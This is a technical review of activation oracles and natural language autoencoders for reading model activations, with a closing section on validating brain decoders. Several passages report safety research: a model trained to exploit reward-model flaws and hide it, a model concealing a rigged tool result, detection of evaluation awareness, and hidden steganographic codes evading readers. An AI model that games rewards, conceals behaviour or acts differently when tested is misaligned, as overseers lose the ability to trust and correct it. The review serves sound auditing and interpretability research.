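An oracle has no separate parts for the two factors on the right. Training rewards it for assigning high probability to the reference answers. If the activation contains no relevant evidence, the best it can do is match p(a|q), the frequencies of the answers to similar questions. Suppose "formal" is the most common training answer about tone, at 30%. An oracle that always writes its most probable answer will write "formal" for every uninformative activation, and the text won't show that the probability was only 0.3. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often answer when confidence is low, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty.

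The yes-or-no training questions are split roughly equally between "yes" and "no" answers, so the base-rate problem applies here too. If an oracle gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for a behaviour found in 1% of models, the corrected probability is again about 0.08, assuming the oracle was calibrated on balanced classes. But an oracle has no single offset to adjust, because its prior can change with every question.

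The wording of the question also affects the prior. Asking for "the secret word" assumes that there is one. In Torrielli and colleagues' tests, many wrong answers were "secret", "password" or "yes", often copied from the question. The order of options can also matter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, then asking again with the options reversed and averaging the results. If naming an option last adds 1 to its log odds, averaging the log odds from the two orders cancels the bias.

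An oracle that gives the same answer to most questions can still have useful information in its scores. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy (changing an answer to please the user), the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.83. Changing the threshold would have made the answers useful. The AUC also varied less than accuracy with the wording of the question.

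The oracle's prior also includes everything in the language model it was built from. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked oracles based on Qwen3 about topics that Qwen3 censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The oracles revealed censored facts more readily without activations than with them. They already contained those facts, and their training had apparently weakened the censorship. A correct answer on such a topic is therefore no evidence that the oracle decoded it from the activations.

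### Difficulty with safety tasks

Jakkli and colleagues tested the published Qwen3 oracles on models that had no implanted secrets and were solving ordinary problems step by step. A language model judged 49.4% of the oracles' responses to be vague. One such response, "The model is uncertain about its calculations", fits almost any maths problem. The training objective naturally favours vague answers because they have a high prior probability of being right. More specific answers were sometimes wildly wrong. For a problem about ice cubes melting in a frying pan, the oracle described the model as considering "the number of eggs laid by the first and second hens".

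The researchers asked the oracle which number a model was about to output for an arithmetic problem. The oracle kept answering "10" or "12", although the true answers in the listed examples ranged from −8,369 to 2,408. The researchers caution that the right number might still have ranked high among the oracle's less probable answers.

Another test used puzzles with or without a key piece of information. The oracle reported missing information in 78% of cases where something was missing, but also in 59% of cases where nothing was. A positive answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 78/59, or 1.3. If information is missing in one puzzle out of ten, a positive answer raises the probability from 0.10 to about 0.13. The oracle did not correctly identify what was missing in any of the 54 cases.

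Jakkli and colleagues' oracle reached an AUC of 0.60 on sycophancy when given the full response. A probe reached 0.77, but they tested it on its own training data, which inflates the score. Bauer and colleagues attribute the oracle's poor result largely to its tendency to answer "No" by default. That may not be the full explanation, because a constant preference for "No" doesn't lower an AUC computed from the answer scores. The dataset had only ten prompts with a hint about the user's preference and ten without, so the estimate of 0.60 is imprecise.

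The oracles did better when the task resembled their training or offered a few options. Given four possible reasons for a change in a model's reasoning, an oracle chose correctly in about 10 of 15 cases, compared with 7 for a language model that read only the corresponding text. An oracle also detected a steering vector that made a model slightly pirate-like, even when the vector was so weak that another language model found no change in the text.

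### Estimating confidence

A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues compared several ways to obtain such a score on the secret-word task, using four oracles and 6,000 samples per method (20 words × 100 conversation prompts × 3 wordings of the question).

One way to measure the oracle's confidence is to ask it for a number from 0 to 100. Another is to sample 20 answers with some randomness and use the share that agree on the most common word. In forced choice, the researchers give the oracle the 20 possible words and compute the probability of each. The AUC in the table is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one.

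| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free text | 41% | 23% | 22% | 43% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 65% | 53% | 59% | 55% |
| AUC, stated confidence | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| AUC, agreement of 20 samples | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| AUC, forced choice | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The Gemma-2-9B oracle's stated confidence was useless because it wrote "100" almost every time but was right only 22% of the time, an average error of 78 percentage points. Its internal probabilities were more informative. Comparing the probabilities of five fixed labels from "very low" to "very high" raised the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.81.

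Forced choice works by restricting the prior to a list of candidate answers. Suppose an oracle gives "secret", which is not a candidate, a probability of 0.40, "moon" 0.10 and the other 19 candidates 0.05 in total. In free text, it writes "secret". Among the candidates alone, "moon" has a probability of 0.10/0.15, or 0.67. When the free-text answer was wrong, the oracle still picked the right word under forced choice in a third to a half of cases. However, the method requires a list of possible answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal does not have.

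Sampling works without a list. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per item on the secret-word task and kept only the items where at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items remained. Out of 1,000 items, the filter would leave about 183 correct answers, compared with 466 without it.

Agreement between samples measures how concentrated the oracle's answers are, whether the activation or the prior is the cause. An oracle that answers "10" to every arithmetic problem might do so in all ten samples. The sampling randomness also needs adjusting for each oracle, although Torrielli and colleagues found that five words with known answers were enough to do this. The choice of layer can matter even more. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle was 41% accurate with activations from three quarters of the way through the target model, but only 6% accurate with activations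 from halfway.

### Changing the training

Bauer and colleagues suspected that many LatentQA questions had taught the oracle to guess, because the activations often didn't contain the answers. To replace these questions, they had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part. The new questions had to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations.

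On a new set of tests, where 0 is chance, this change raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.310. The score rose to 0.435 when the researchers also used activations from five layers, trained on text the target model had written, and injected the activations more strongly. A separate score for avoiding invented details, adjusted for the answers being more specific, rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The researchers still describe the gains in capability as marginal. Oracles trained on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them, so a probe remains the simpler choice when labelled examples exist. The researchers expect natural language autoencoders to provide better initial training.

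The choice of target model can also cause problems. Oracles trained on a modified model's activations can develop blind spots for particular concepts (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026).

Predictive concept decoders, introduced by Huang, Choi and colleagues in 2025, use an encoder to reduce the activations to a short list of concepts, and a language model then answers the question from that list. This bottleneck makes some guesses easier to spot. If the answer mentions a dog but nothing on the list relates to dogs, the dog probably came from the language model's prior.

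### Oracles for image generators

*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) describes an oracle for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion model that generates an image in 28 steps. A small network compresses the diffusion model's 1,024 activation vectors, one for each patch of the image, into 64 vectors that a language model can process. The researchers trained the oracle on 2.5 million questions and answers about the finished images.

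The table shows the accuracy at step 6, when much of the image is still blurred. Some questions are about details in the user's prompt, and others are about details the generator added. A language model judged the answers.

| Input, besides the question | Details in the prompt | Added details |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Activations from other images | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Image decoded at step 6, read by a vision-language model | 24.0% | 43.5% |
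| Correct activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

The score without activations measures how often the oracle's prior alone gives the right answer. For added details, it did so more than a third of the time, even though the researchers had filtered out training questions that were easy to guess. Providing the correct activations raised the score by about 31 percentage points. Answers based on the activations were also better than those based on the partly finished image, so the activations contained information about the result that the vision-language model couldn't read from that image.

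Yamamoto and colleagues then used the oracle to find which parts of the generator determine a given attribute, such as whether the image looks like an oil painting or a watercolour. They scored 1,375 components by their estimated effect on the oracle's answer. When they replaced the outputs of the top four with those from an image with a different attribute, the attribute changed in 56% of cases, compared with 33% for components chosen with the vision-language model and 8% for random ones. The information the oracle reads is therefore at least partly connected to what the generator uses. However, each oracle was trained for one step of the process, and its accuracy fell at steps further from that one.

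## Checking a description by rebuilding the activation

Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, so their training covers only what researchers already know about the activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need such answers. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the description omits what distinguishes this activation from others, the reconstruction should be poor. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method and tested it on Anthropic's Claude models.

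### From activation to text and back

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target model. The activation verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation, rescaled to a fixed length, replaces the embedding of a placeholder token. It then writes a description of a few short paragraphs, without access to the target model's input text. The activation reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the description, and a trained linear map with an offset turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

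Write *c* for the description and ĥ(c) for the reconstruction. Training minimises the average squared error

L = E‖h − ĥ(c)‖²

over many activations, all scaled to length 1. The researchers report accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the mean activation. This is the same measure as R² for a single voxel, applied to whole activation vectors. If the activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

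The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, which has never received a later layer's activation as an input, so without preparation it writes nonsense. To give both the verbalizer and the reconstructor a warm start, the researchers cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the features a language model would use there to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

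Claude saw only the texts, so its summaries are guesses about the activations. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which different warm starts led to similar reconstruction accuracy but to explanations that differed in plausibility.

After the warm start, the two halves train together by repeating four steps:

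1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each description.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the descriptions with smaller errors more probable, with a penalty if the verbalizer drifts too far from its warm-started version.
4. The reconstructor adjusts its weights to reduce its errors on the same descriptions.

The FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, reaching between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions also became more informative, though sometimes only slightly. In a set of classification tasks, accuracy based on descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations rose from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on such tasks, so they use the scores only to compare NLAs with each other.

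### A Bayesian reading of the training objective

The NLA's inventors don't present it as a Bayesian decoder, but a form of Bayes' rule follows from its training objective. The derivation treats the reconstructor as fixed and assumes that the verbalizer can learn any distribution over descriptions. Let π(c|h) be the probability that the verbalizer writes *c*, and π₀(c|h) the probability under its warm-started version, the reference. For a reward r(h,c), training maximises

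Σ π(c|h) [r(h,c) − β log(π(c|h) / π₀(c|h))]

where the sum runs over all descriptions. The part multiplied by β is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities have moved from the reference. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same combination of a reward and a KL penalty in the training of chatbots.

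Now define

π*(c|h) = π₀(c|h) exp(r(h,c)/β) / Z(h)

where Z(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(h) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on the verbalizer. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only if the two distributions match, so the best verbalizer is π*.

If the reward is the negative squared error, the exponential factor is exp(−‖h − ĥ(c)‖²/β), which is a Gaussian likelihood with noise variance β/2 in each dimension. The formula then has the form of a prior times a likelihood, with the reference as the prior and the reconstructor as the encoding model. Lek and colleagues make the likelihood part of this argument, noting that for vectors of length 1, the squared-error reward is, up to scale and a constant, a log-likelihood for a distribution on the sphere centred on the reconstruction.

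Suppose the reference gives "a short rhyming poem" a probability of 0.20 and "a rhyme about a rabbit" a probability of 0.02, and their squared errors are 0.5 and 0.2. If β = 0.1, the likelihood ratio is exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20, which makes the rabbit description about twice as probable as the general one. If β = 0.3, the ratio is exp(0.3/0.3), or about 2.7, and the general description remains about 3.7 times as probable.

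A real NLA departs from Bayes' rule because π₀(c|h) already depends on the activation, whereas a prior does not. The same evidence can therefore count twice. If the activation favours "rabbit" over "mouse" by three to one, and both the reference and the reconstructor reflect this, the verbalizer favours "rabbit" by nine to one.

The researchers also used a logarithm in the reward, originally to limit the influence of very large errors. If the reward is −log‖h − ĥ(c)‖², the exponential factor becomes a power of the error and is no longer Gaussian. Halving the error then raises the reward by the same amount whether the error falls from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.04 to 0.02. In informal experiments, removing the logarithm slowed training but improved the writing at a given FVE.

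The most serious departure is that during joint training the reconstructor learns from the verbalizer's own texts, whether or not they are true, whereas a brain decoder's encoding model learns from photographs the subject actually saw. If the verbalizer wrote "cat" for every dog activation, the reconstructor could learn to turn "cat" into a dog activation, and the false description would receive a high reward. This possibility supports the argument of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can single out an activation without explaining it.

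### Editing a description to change the output

The reconstructor also makes it possible to test a description by changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They then reconstructed an activation from each version and used the difference Δ to change the model's own activation:

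h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers describe the steering as successful only about half of the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, although it did in Claude Haiku 3.5.

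The edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers would bring a penalty, and applied the resulting change at one token of the system prompt. This produced odd answers more often than a random change of the same kind did, although the edit didn't name any number.

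This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

### Tracing strange behaviour to its cause

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the answer began. The prompt mentioned vodka, but these references started before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

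The researchers examined five such transcripts, with answers in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming answer and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This suggested that some training examples had paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. The researchers could check this hypothesis without relying on the descriptions, and they later found training data of exactly this kind.

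In another case, the researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features influence an output, supported this account. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

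### Signs that a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness and usually detect it from what the model writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for it in NLA descriptions instead. They selected 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a language model found a reference to testing in the description of any of those tokens. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model 97% of the time.

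Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the measure flagged 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The measure also flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and fewer than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

Nobody can observe how the model interprets the situation, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected under three manipulations.

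- **Tests compared with real use.** The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, no response mentioned a test. Among 50 internal coding transcripts, it flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.
- **Steering.** The researchers added or subtracted a vector computed from prompts that did or did not state that the model was undergoing testing. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure.
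- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to resemble ordinary requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, but several of the drops were within the range of chance.

Steering is useful evidence because it changes the activations directly, but it shows only that the NLA can detect this vector. Comparing tests with real use has a different weakness, because a verbalizer might recognise benchmark-like text and write "benchmark" even if the target model had not concluded that the text was a benchmark.

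The percentages also depend on the rule that a transcript is flagged if even one of its 50 descriptions refers to testing. If one description in 250 did so by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the rule would flag 18% of transcripts. The low rates on real conversations suggest that mistakes are less frequent than that in ordinary text. The rule can also miss clear cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it flagged fewer transcripts than a search of the model's written responses did, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely fell near the relevant passage. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

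### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

The researchers also tested whether NLAs help find a hidden motive. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained in earlier work to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its training data described a fictitious Oxford study of 52 such flaws, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so.

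An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could question the model and use various tools. The agent succeeded if it found that the model was knowingly exploiting flaws in reward models. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the model's training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, agents succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the motive that connected them.

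An NLA increased the success rate at least fourfold, but about six out of seven audits still failed. It did not significantly increase the number of quirks that the agents found. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the fictitious study, did well without an NLA because they found the study almost immediately.

The NLA's own training texts did not include the study, but its two halves started as copies of the misaligned model, which already contained knowledge of the study. The result shows that an NLA can bring out such knowledge, but not that every mention of the study came from the activation. The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA trained on a later layer did not mention reward models in a preliminary test. The grading rules may also have helped, because the researchers had added a clause that gave credit for evidence from the model's internals,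 which they thought the earlier rules undervalued.

### Which claims are false

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are fluent but false statements about the text. For example, a description of the carrot couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract claims from descriptions and check them against the source texts. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about specific details such as names or quotations. False claims were usually still related to the text. For instance, one description of a passage on Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the passage did not mention.

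A true claim was also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so the researchers advise users to look for recurring themes and not to trust single details. The rule is reasonable for claims about the text, where the researchers could check it, but they had no comparable way to check claims about the model's reasoning.

In principle, the reconstructor could identify false claims, because deleting a claim that doesn't reflect the activation should hardly affect the reconstruction. On average, deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to be a reliable test of any individual claim.

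Lek and colleagues measured how many claims in a description were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. They tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, then trained new ones with the same method and with their own variant, Flow-NLA.

| Target model | Released NLA | Same method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
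| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | not trained | not trained |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | not trained | not trained |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | not released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

These rates are very high, but an unsupported claim can still be true of the activation. For example, a description may correctly state what the model is going to write next, even if nothing in the text so far supports it. The released NLAs' descriptions also contained plenty of usable information, since a language model that read only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time.

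Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, while Lek and colleagues found that the rate of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. These results don't directly conflict, because the teams used different target models and judges. Neither team found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate.

### Rewarding more than a single best guess

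Part of the problem may be that the reconstructor has to output a single activation. Suppose activations point left, right, up or down with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, which doubles the probability of the true direction from 1/4 to 1/2. But left and right average to zero, so no single guess does better with the description than without it, and the expected squared error stays at 2.

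Flow-NLA rewards this kind of information. Its reconstructor is a diffusion model that models the full range of activations compatible with a description, and the verbalizer's reward approximates the log-likelihood of the real activation. In the example, "horizontal" earns a reward of log 2, or about 0.69. In Bayesian terms, the method replaces a single-peaked likelihood with one that can have several peaks.

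Flow-NLA's descriptions gave about the same accuracy on classification questions as the original method's and contained fewer unsupported claims, but most of their claims still had no support in the text. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that training can still reward unsupported wording, because the reward favours descriptions that predict the activation over those supported by the text.

### Hidden codes between the two halves

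The verbalizer could also use steganography, passing information to the reconstructor in a way that a reader can't see, such as through the order of paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the points in each description, paraphrasing them or translating them into French before reconstruction. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or cutting a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but those changes also remove ordinary information.

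The tests provide good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. They can't rule out a code based on meaning, since a code that used "cat" to describe a dog activation would still work after paraphrase and translation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a case in which the reconstruction depended on the wording of a claim even though the claim was false.

In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The warm start and the KL penalty have prevented this so far, but the researchers think enough further training would probably lead to steganography.

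### Cost and later changes to training

Raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of longer transcripts.

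*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reduces the computation needed by averaging activations over a window of several tokens and describing the average. How well this works depends on how long the relevant information persists. Secret words became harder to recover as the window grew, because most of the evidence was at the start of the model's reply. Signs that a model had invented a fact became easier to detect as the window grew, until it was longer than the invented passage.

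The paper also tested whether NLAs can reveal information that a model doesn't report. Qwen3-8B estimated the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the questions, it was more accurate when it read a few NLA descriptions than when it read the text itself. The descriptions contained useful information, but the verbalizer may have inferred some of it from other content in the activation.

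The researchers added a short final training phase in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

Longer training did not always help either. All the test scores rose during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but scores fell for identifying a book's period and for mentioning a plausible method of solving a maths problem. The paper suggests that details that matter more for reconstruction may replace details useful to an auditor.

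Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained verbalizers to answer questions, as activation oracles do. These verbalizers did better than oracles that had no earlier training on activations. But models that had first learned to reproduce the preceding text often did just as well and took less compute. The NLA's main advantage is therefore still that it can suggest ideas without a question.

### An independent version

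Chalnev developed much the same method independently in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026). That version uses the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, limits descriptions to 128 tokens and starts from oracle training instead of summaries. The cosine similarity between original and reconstructed activations reached about 0.8.

The descriptions often kept the structure of a situation but changed the details. In one problem, Alice gives apples to Bob, but the description of the activation at "She" referred to a girl named Sarah giving away marbles. Linear probes classified film reviews as positive or negative with 88.5% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for a language model reading the descriptions.

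Chalnev also tested activations from just before the model answered an arithmetic problem. For problems with two-digit answers, the descriptions never contained the right number, and only 52% contained its first digit. A linear probe recovered the first digit every time, so the activation contained information that was missing from the descriptions. A description may also contain an answer that the target model hasn't yet computed, if the verbalizer can infer the problem from the activation and solve it.

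### Describing the difference between two activations

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the released NLAs can describe combinations of activations, although their training used only single ones. They started with word analogies. For "man is to king as woman is to queen", they computed

h(king) − h(man) + h(woman)

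and checked whether the description of the result contained "queen". Across about 30,000 such combinations and four models, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the target word, and almost none named the subtracted word. The target still appeared in 77% to 82% of descriptions when the researchers kept only analogies in which the third word ("woman" in the example) never evoked it by itself.

The same approach can show what further training has changed in a model. The researchers subtracted the original model's activation from the trained model's activation for the same text and had the verbalizer describe the difference. They used models with secret words, like those in the tests of activation oracles. The descriptions revealed the word for most of these models, often at tokens that come before the user's prompt, so an auditor could find it without designing a special question or having the model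 write anything. However, the verbalizer often produced "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" whatever the secret word was, so the high scores for these two words partly reflect its general tendency to produce them.

A harder test used three models trained on narrow sets of bad advice. An agent tried to work out the purpose of the training and received a grade from 1 to 5. The activation difference lens in the table combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering. The agent in the last column had no information about activations but could send up to five prompts to both the original and the trained model.

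| Training data | Activation difference lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The NLA did better than prompts alone but worse on average than the other two methods. It had been trained to describe a text's genre and format first, and it usually did, mentioning subjects such as finance only in passing. The agent often took the repeated comments on format as the main finding.

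Blasi Núñez and colleagues then trained two of the NLAs further, with a bonus for naming the right word in analogies and in six of the secret-word models. On seven other secret-word models kept for testing, the share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. The Qwen descriptions rarely named another model's secret word, which suggests that the verbalizer had become better at reading the differences and was not just listing more nouns.

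## How decoded content is tested

A decoded image or description can look right even if the decoder learned little from the activations. An image generator produces convincing pictures whatever input it receives, and a language model can often guess what a text is about. Let T mean that the decoder recovered the content and C that its output looks convincing. Bayes' rule then gives

P(T|C) / P(¬T|C) = [P(T) / P(¬T)] × [P(C|T) / P(C|¬T)]

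where ¬T means that the decoder did not recover the content. The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a convincing output supports the decoder. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, argue that this ratio depends mainly on its denominator, the probability of a convincing output from a decoder that has failed. The numerator is usually close to 1 for any good decoder.

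In their illustration, an observer imagines a million possible outputs and estimates the chance of a lucky match at one in a million. If the generator effectively chooses among only 50 kinds of output, the chance is one in 50. For a decoder that produces a convincing output 90% of the time when it works, the likelihood ratio is then 0.9 × 50 = 45, rather than the 900,000 implied by the observer's estimate. Picking the best of 20 independent attempts raises the chance of a lucky match to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 0.33, so the ratio can't exceed about 3. Sharper images lead the observer to imagine more possible outputs without adding evidence.

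Many successful examples may add little evidence, because outputs from the same generator can all look convincing for the same reason. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend directly measuring how often results look convincing when the data lack the relevant signal. Researchers can do this by running the whole procedure on such data, including any selection of the best outputs.

### What each test can establish

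The table orders six common tests roughly by how much evidence success on each can provide. The order is not strict, since a retrieval test with good controls can be better evidence than an intervention without controls.

| Test | What success supports | What the decoder could still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Identification among a few candidates | The output varies with the content | Any detail beyond a broad category |
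| Similarity score | The output resembles the content in one measured respect | Every other resemblance, and any use of the activations if the prior alone scores well |
| Retrieval from a large pool | The output is specific to one item | A true description of that item |
| Activation reconstruction | The description contains enough information to rebuild much of the activation | True claims |
| Planted content | The decoder can find something researchers put into the network | The ability to find content that arose in ordinary training |
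| Intervention | Changing the decoded state affects the output as predicted | Evidence against other descriptions that predict the same effect |

### Identification, similarity and retrieval

In two-way identification, the comparison with one other test image described earlier, a decoder can score well with very little information. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, calculated the score of a decoder that recovers only an image's category. Suppose the test images fall evenly into *k* categories. The decoder has to guess when both candidates belong to the same category, and otherwise it is right with probability *q*:

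accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

When *q* = 1, the accuracy is 75% with two categories and 98.75% with 40. The second figure is higher than the best CLIP score (96.8%) among the six systems compared earlier on the Natural Scenes Dataset. Scores at that level therefore don't prove that a decoder recovered anything specific to the individual image.

A decoder can score well on structure without showing a recognisable object, or score well on meaning with the wrong layout. One 2026 pipeline for the same dataset decodes layout and meaning separately. Its layout signal alone produced a coloured blur with an SSIM of 0.520 and a pixel correlation of 0.455, but the blur matched the right image only 51.9% of the time in two-way comparisons based on the Inception network. Images generated from meaning alone reached 95.4% in those comparisons, but their pixel correlation was only 0.148. Combining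 both signals gave an SSIM of 0.371 and 94.1% in the Inception comparisons.

A decoder that identifies only an image's category is less likely to pass when it must retrieve the image from a large pool. If 300 candidates fall evenly into 40 categories, a decoder that always finds the right category and guesses within it will choose the right image 13% of the time. The pipeline's neural-network decoder chose correctly from 300 test images 45.7% of the time, so it probably distinguished between images of the same kind. Its ridge regression decoder was correct 17.0% of the time, only slightly more often than a decoder that identifies just the category.

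### Spurious reconstruction from brain activity

Shirakawa and colleagues examined Brain-Diffuser, by Ozcelik and VanRullen, and StableDiffusionReconstruction, by Takagi and Nishimoto, which both use decoded text features to guide an image generator. They compared these with iCNN, an older method that predicts an image network's features from a brain scan and searches for an image with those features.

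On the Natural Scenes Dataset, Brain-Diffuser reproduced most of the layout and meaning of the test images, and StableDiffusionReconstruction captured their meaning. The researchers then applied both methods to Deeprecon, whose test set contains artificial shapes and photographs from categories absent from the training set. They collected five captions for each training image so that the text-guided methods could run.

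The text-guided methods did much worse on Deeprecon, although their images still looked realistic. Even when the subject had seen a simple geometric shape, these methods produced a realistic picture that looked nothing like it. The iCNN reconstructions were less realistic but resembled the original images on both datasets.

One possible explanation is that the test images resemble the training images. When Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the text features of the Natural Scenes Dataset, they found about 40 clusters, each of which a single word could describe, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The training and test images shared these clusters. Many test images also had close matches in the training set with nearly the same composition.

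The researchers next compared each set of features decoded from a test scan with the true features of the image shown and of all 8,859 training images. If decoding had captured the individual image, that image's true features should have been the closest match. For the CLIP features used by Brain-Diffuser, they almost never were. This test is strict, because a small error can make a similar training image the closest match. But features from the middle layers of the network used by iCNN did moderately well against the same candidates.

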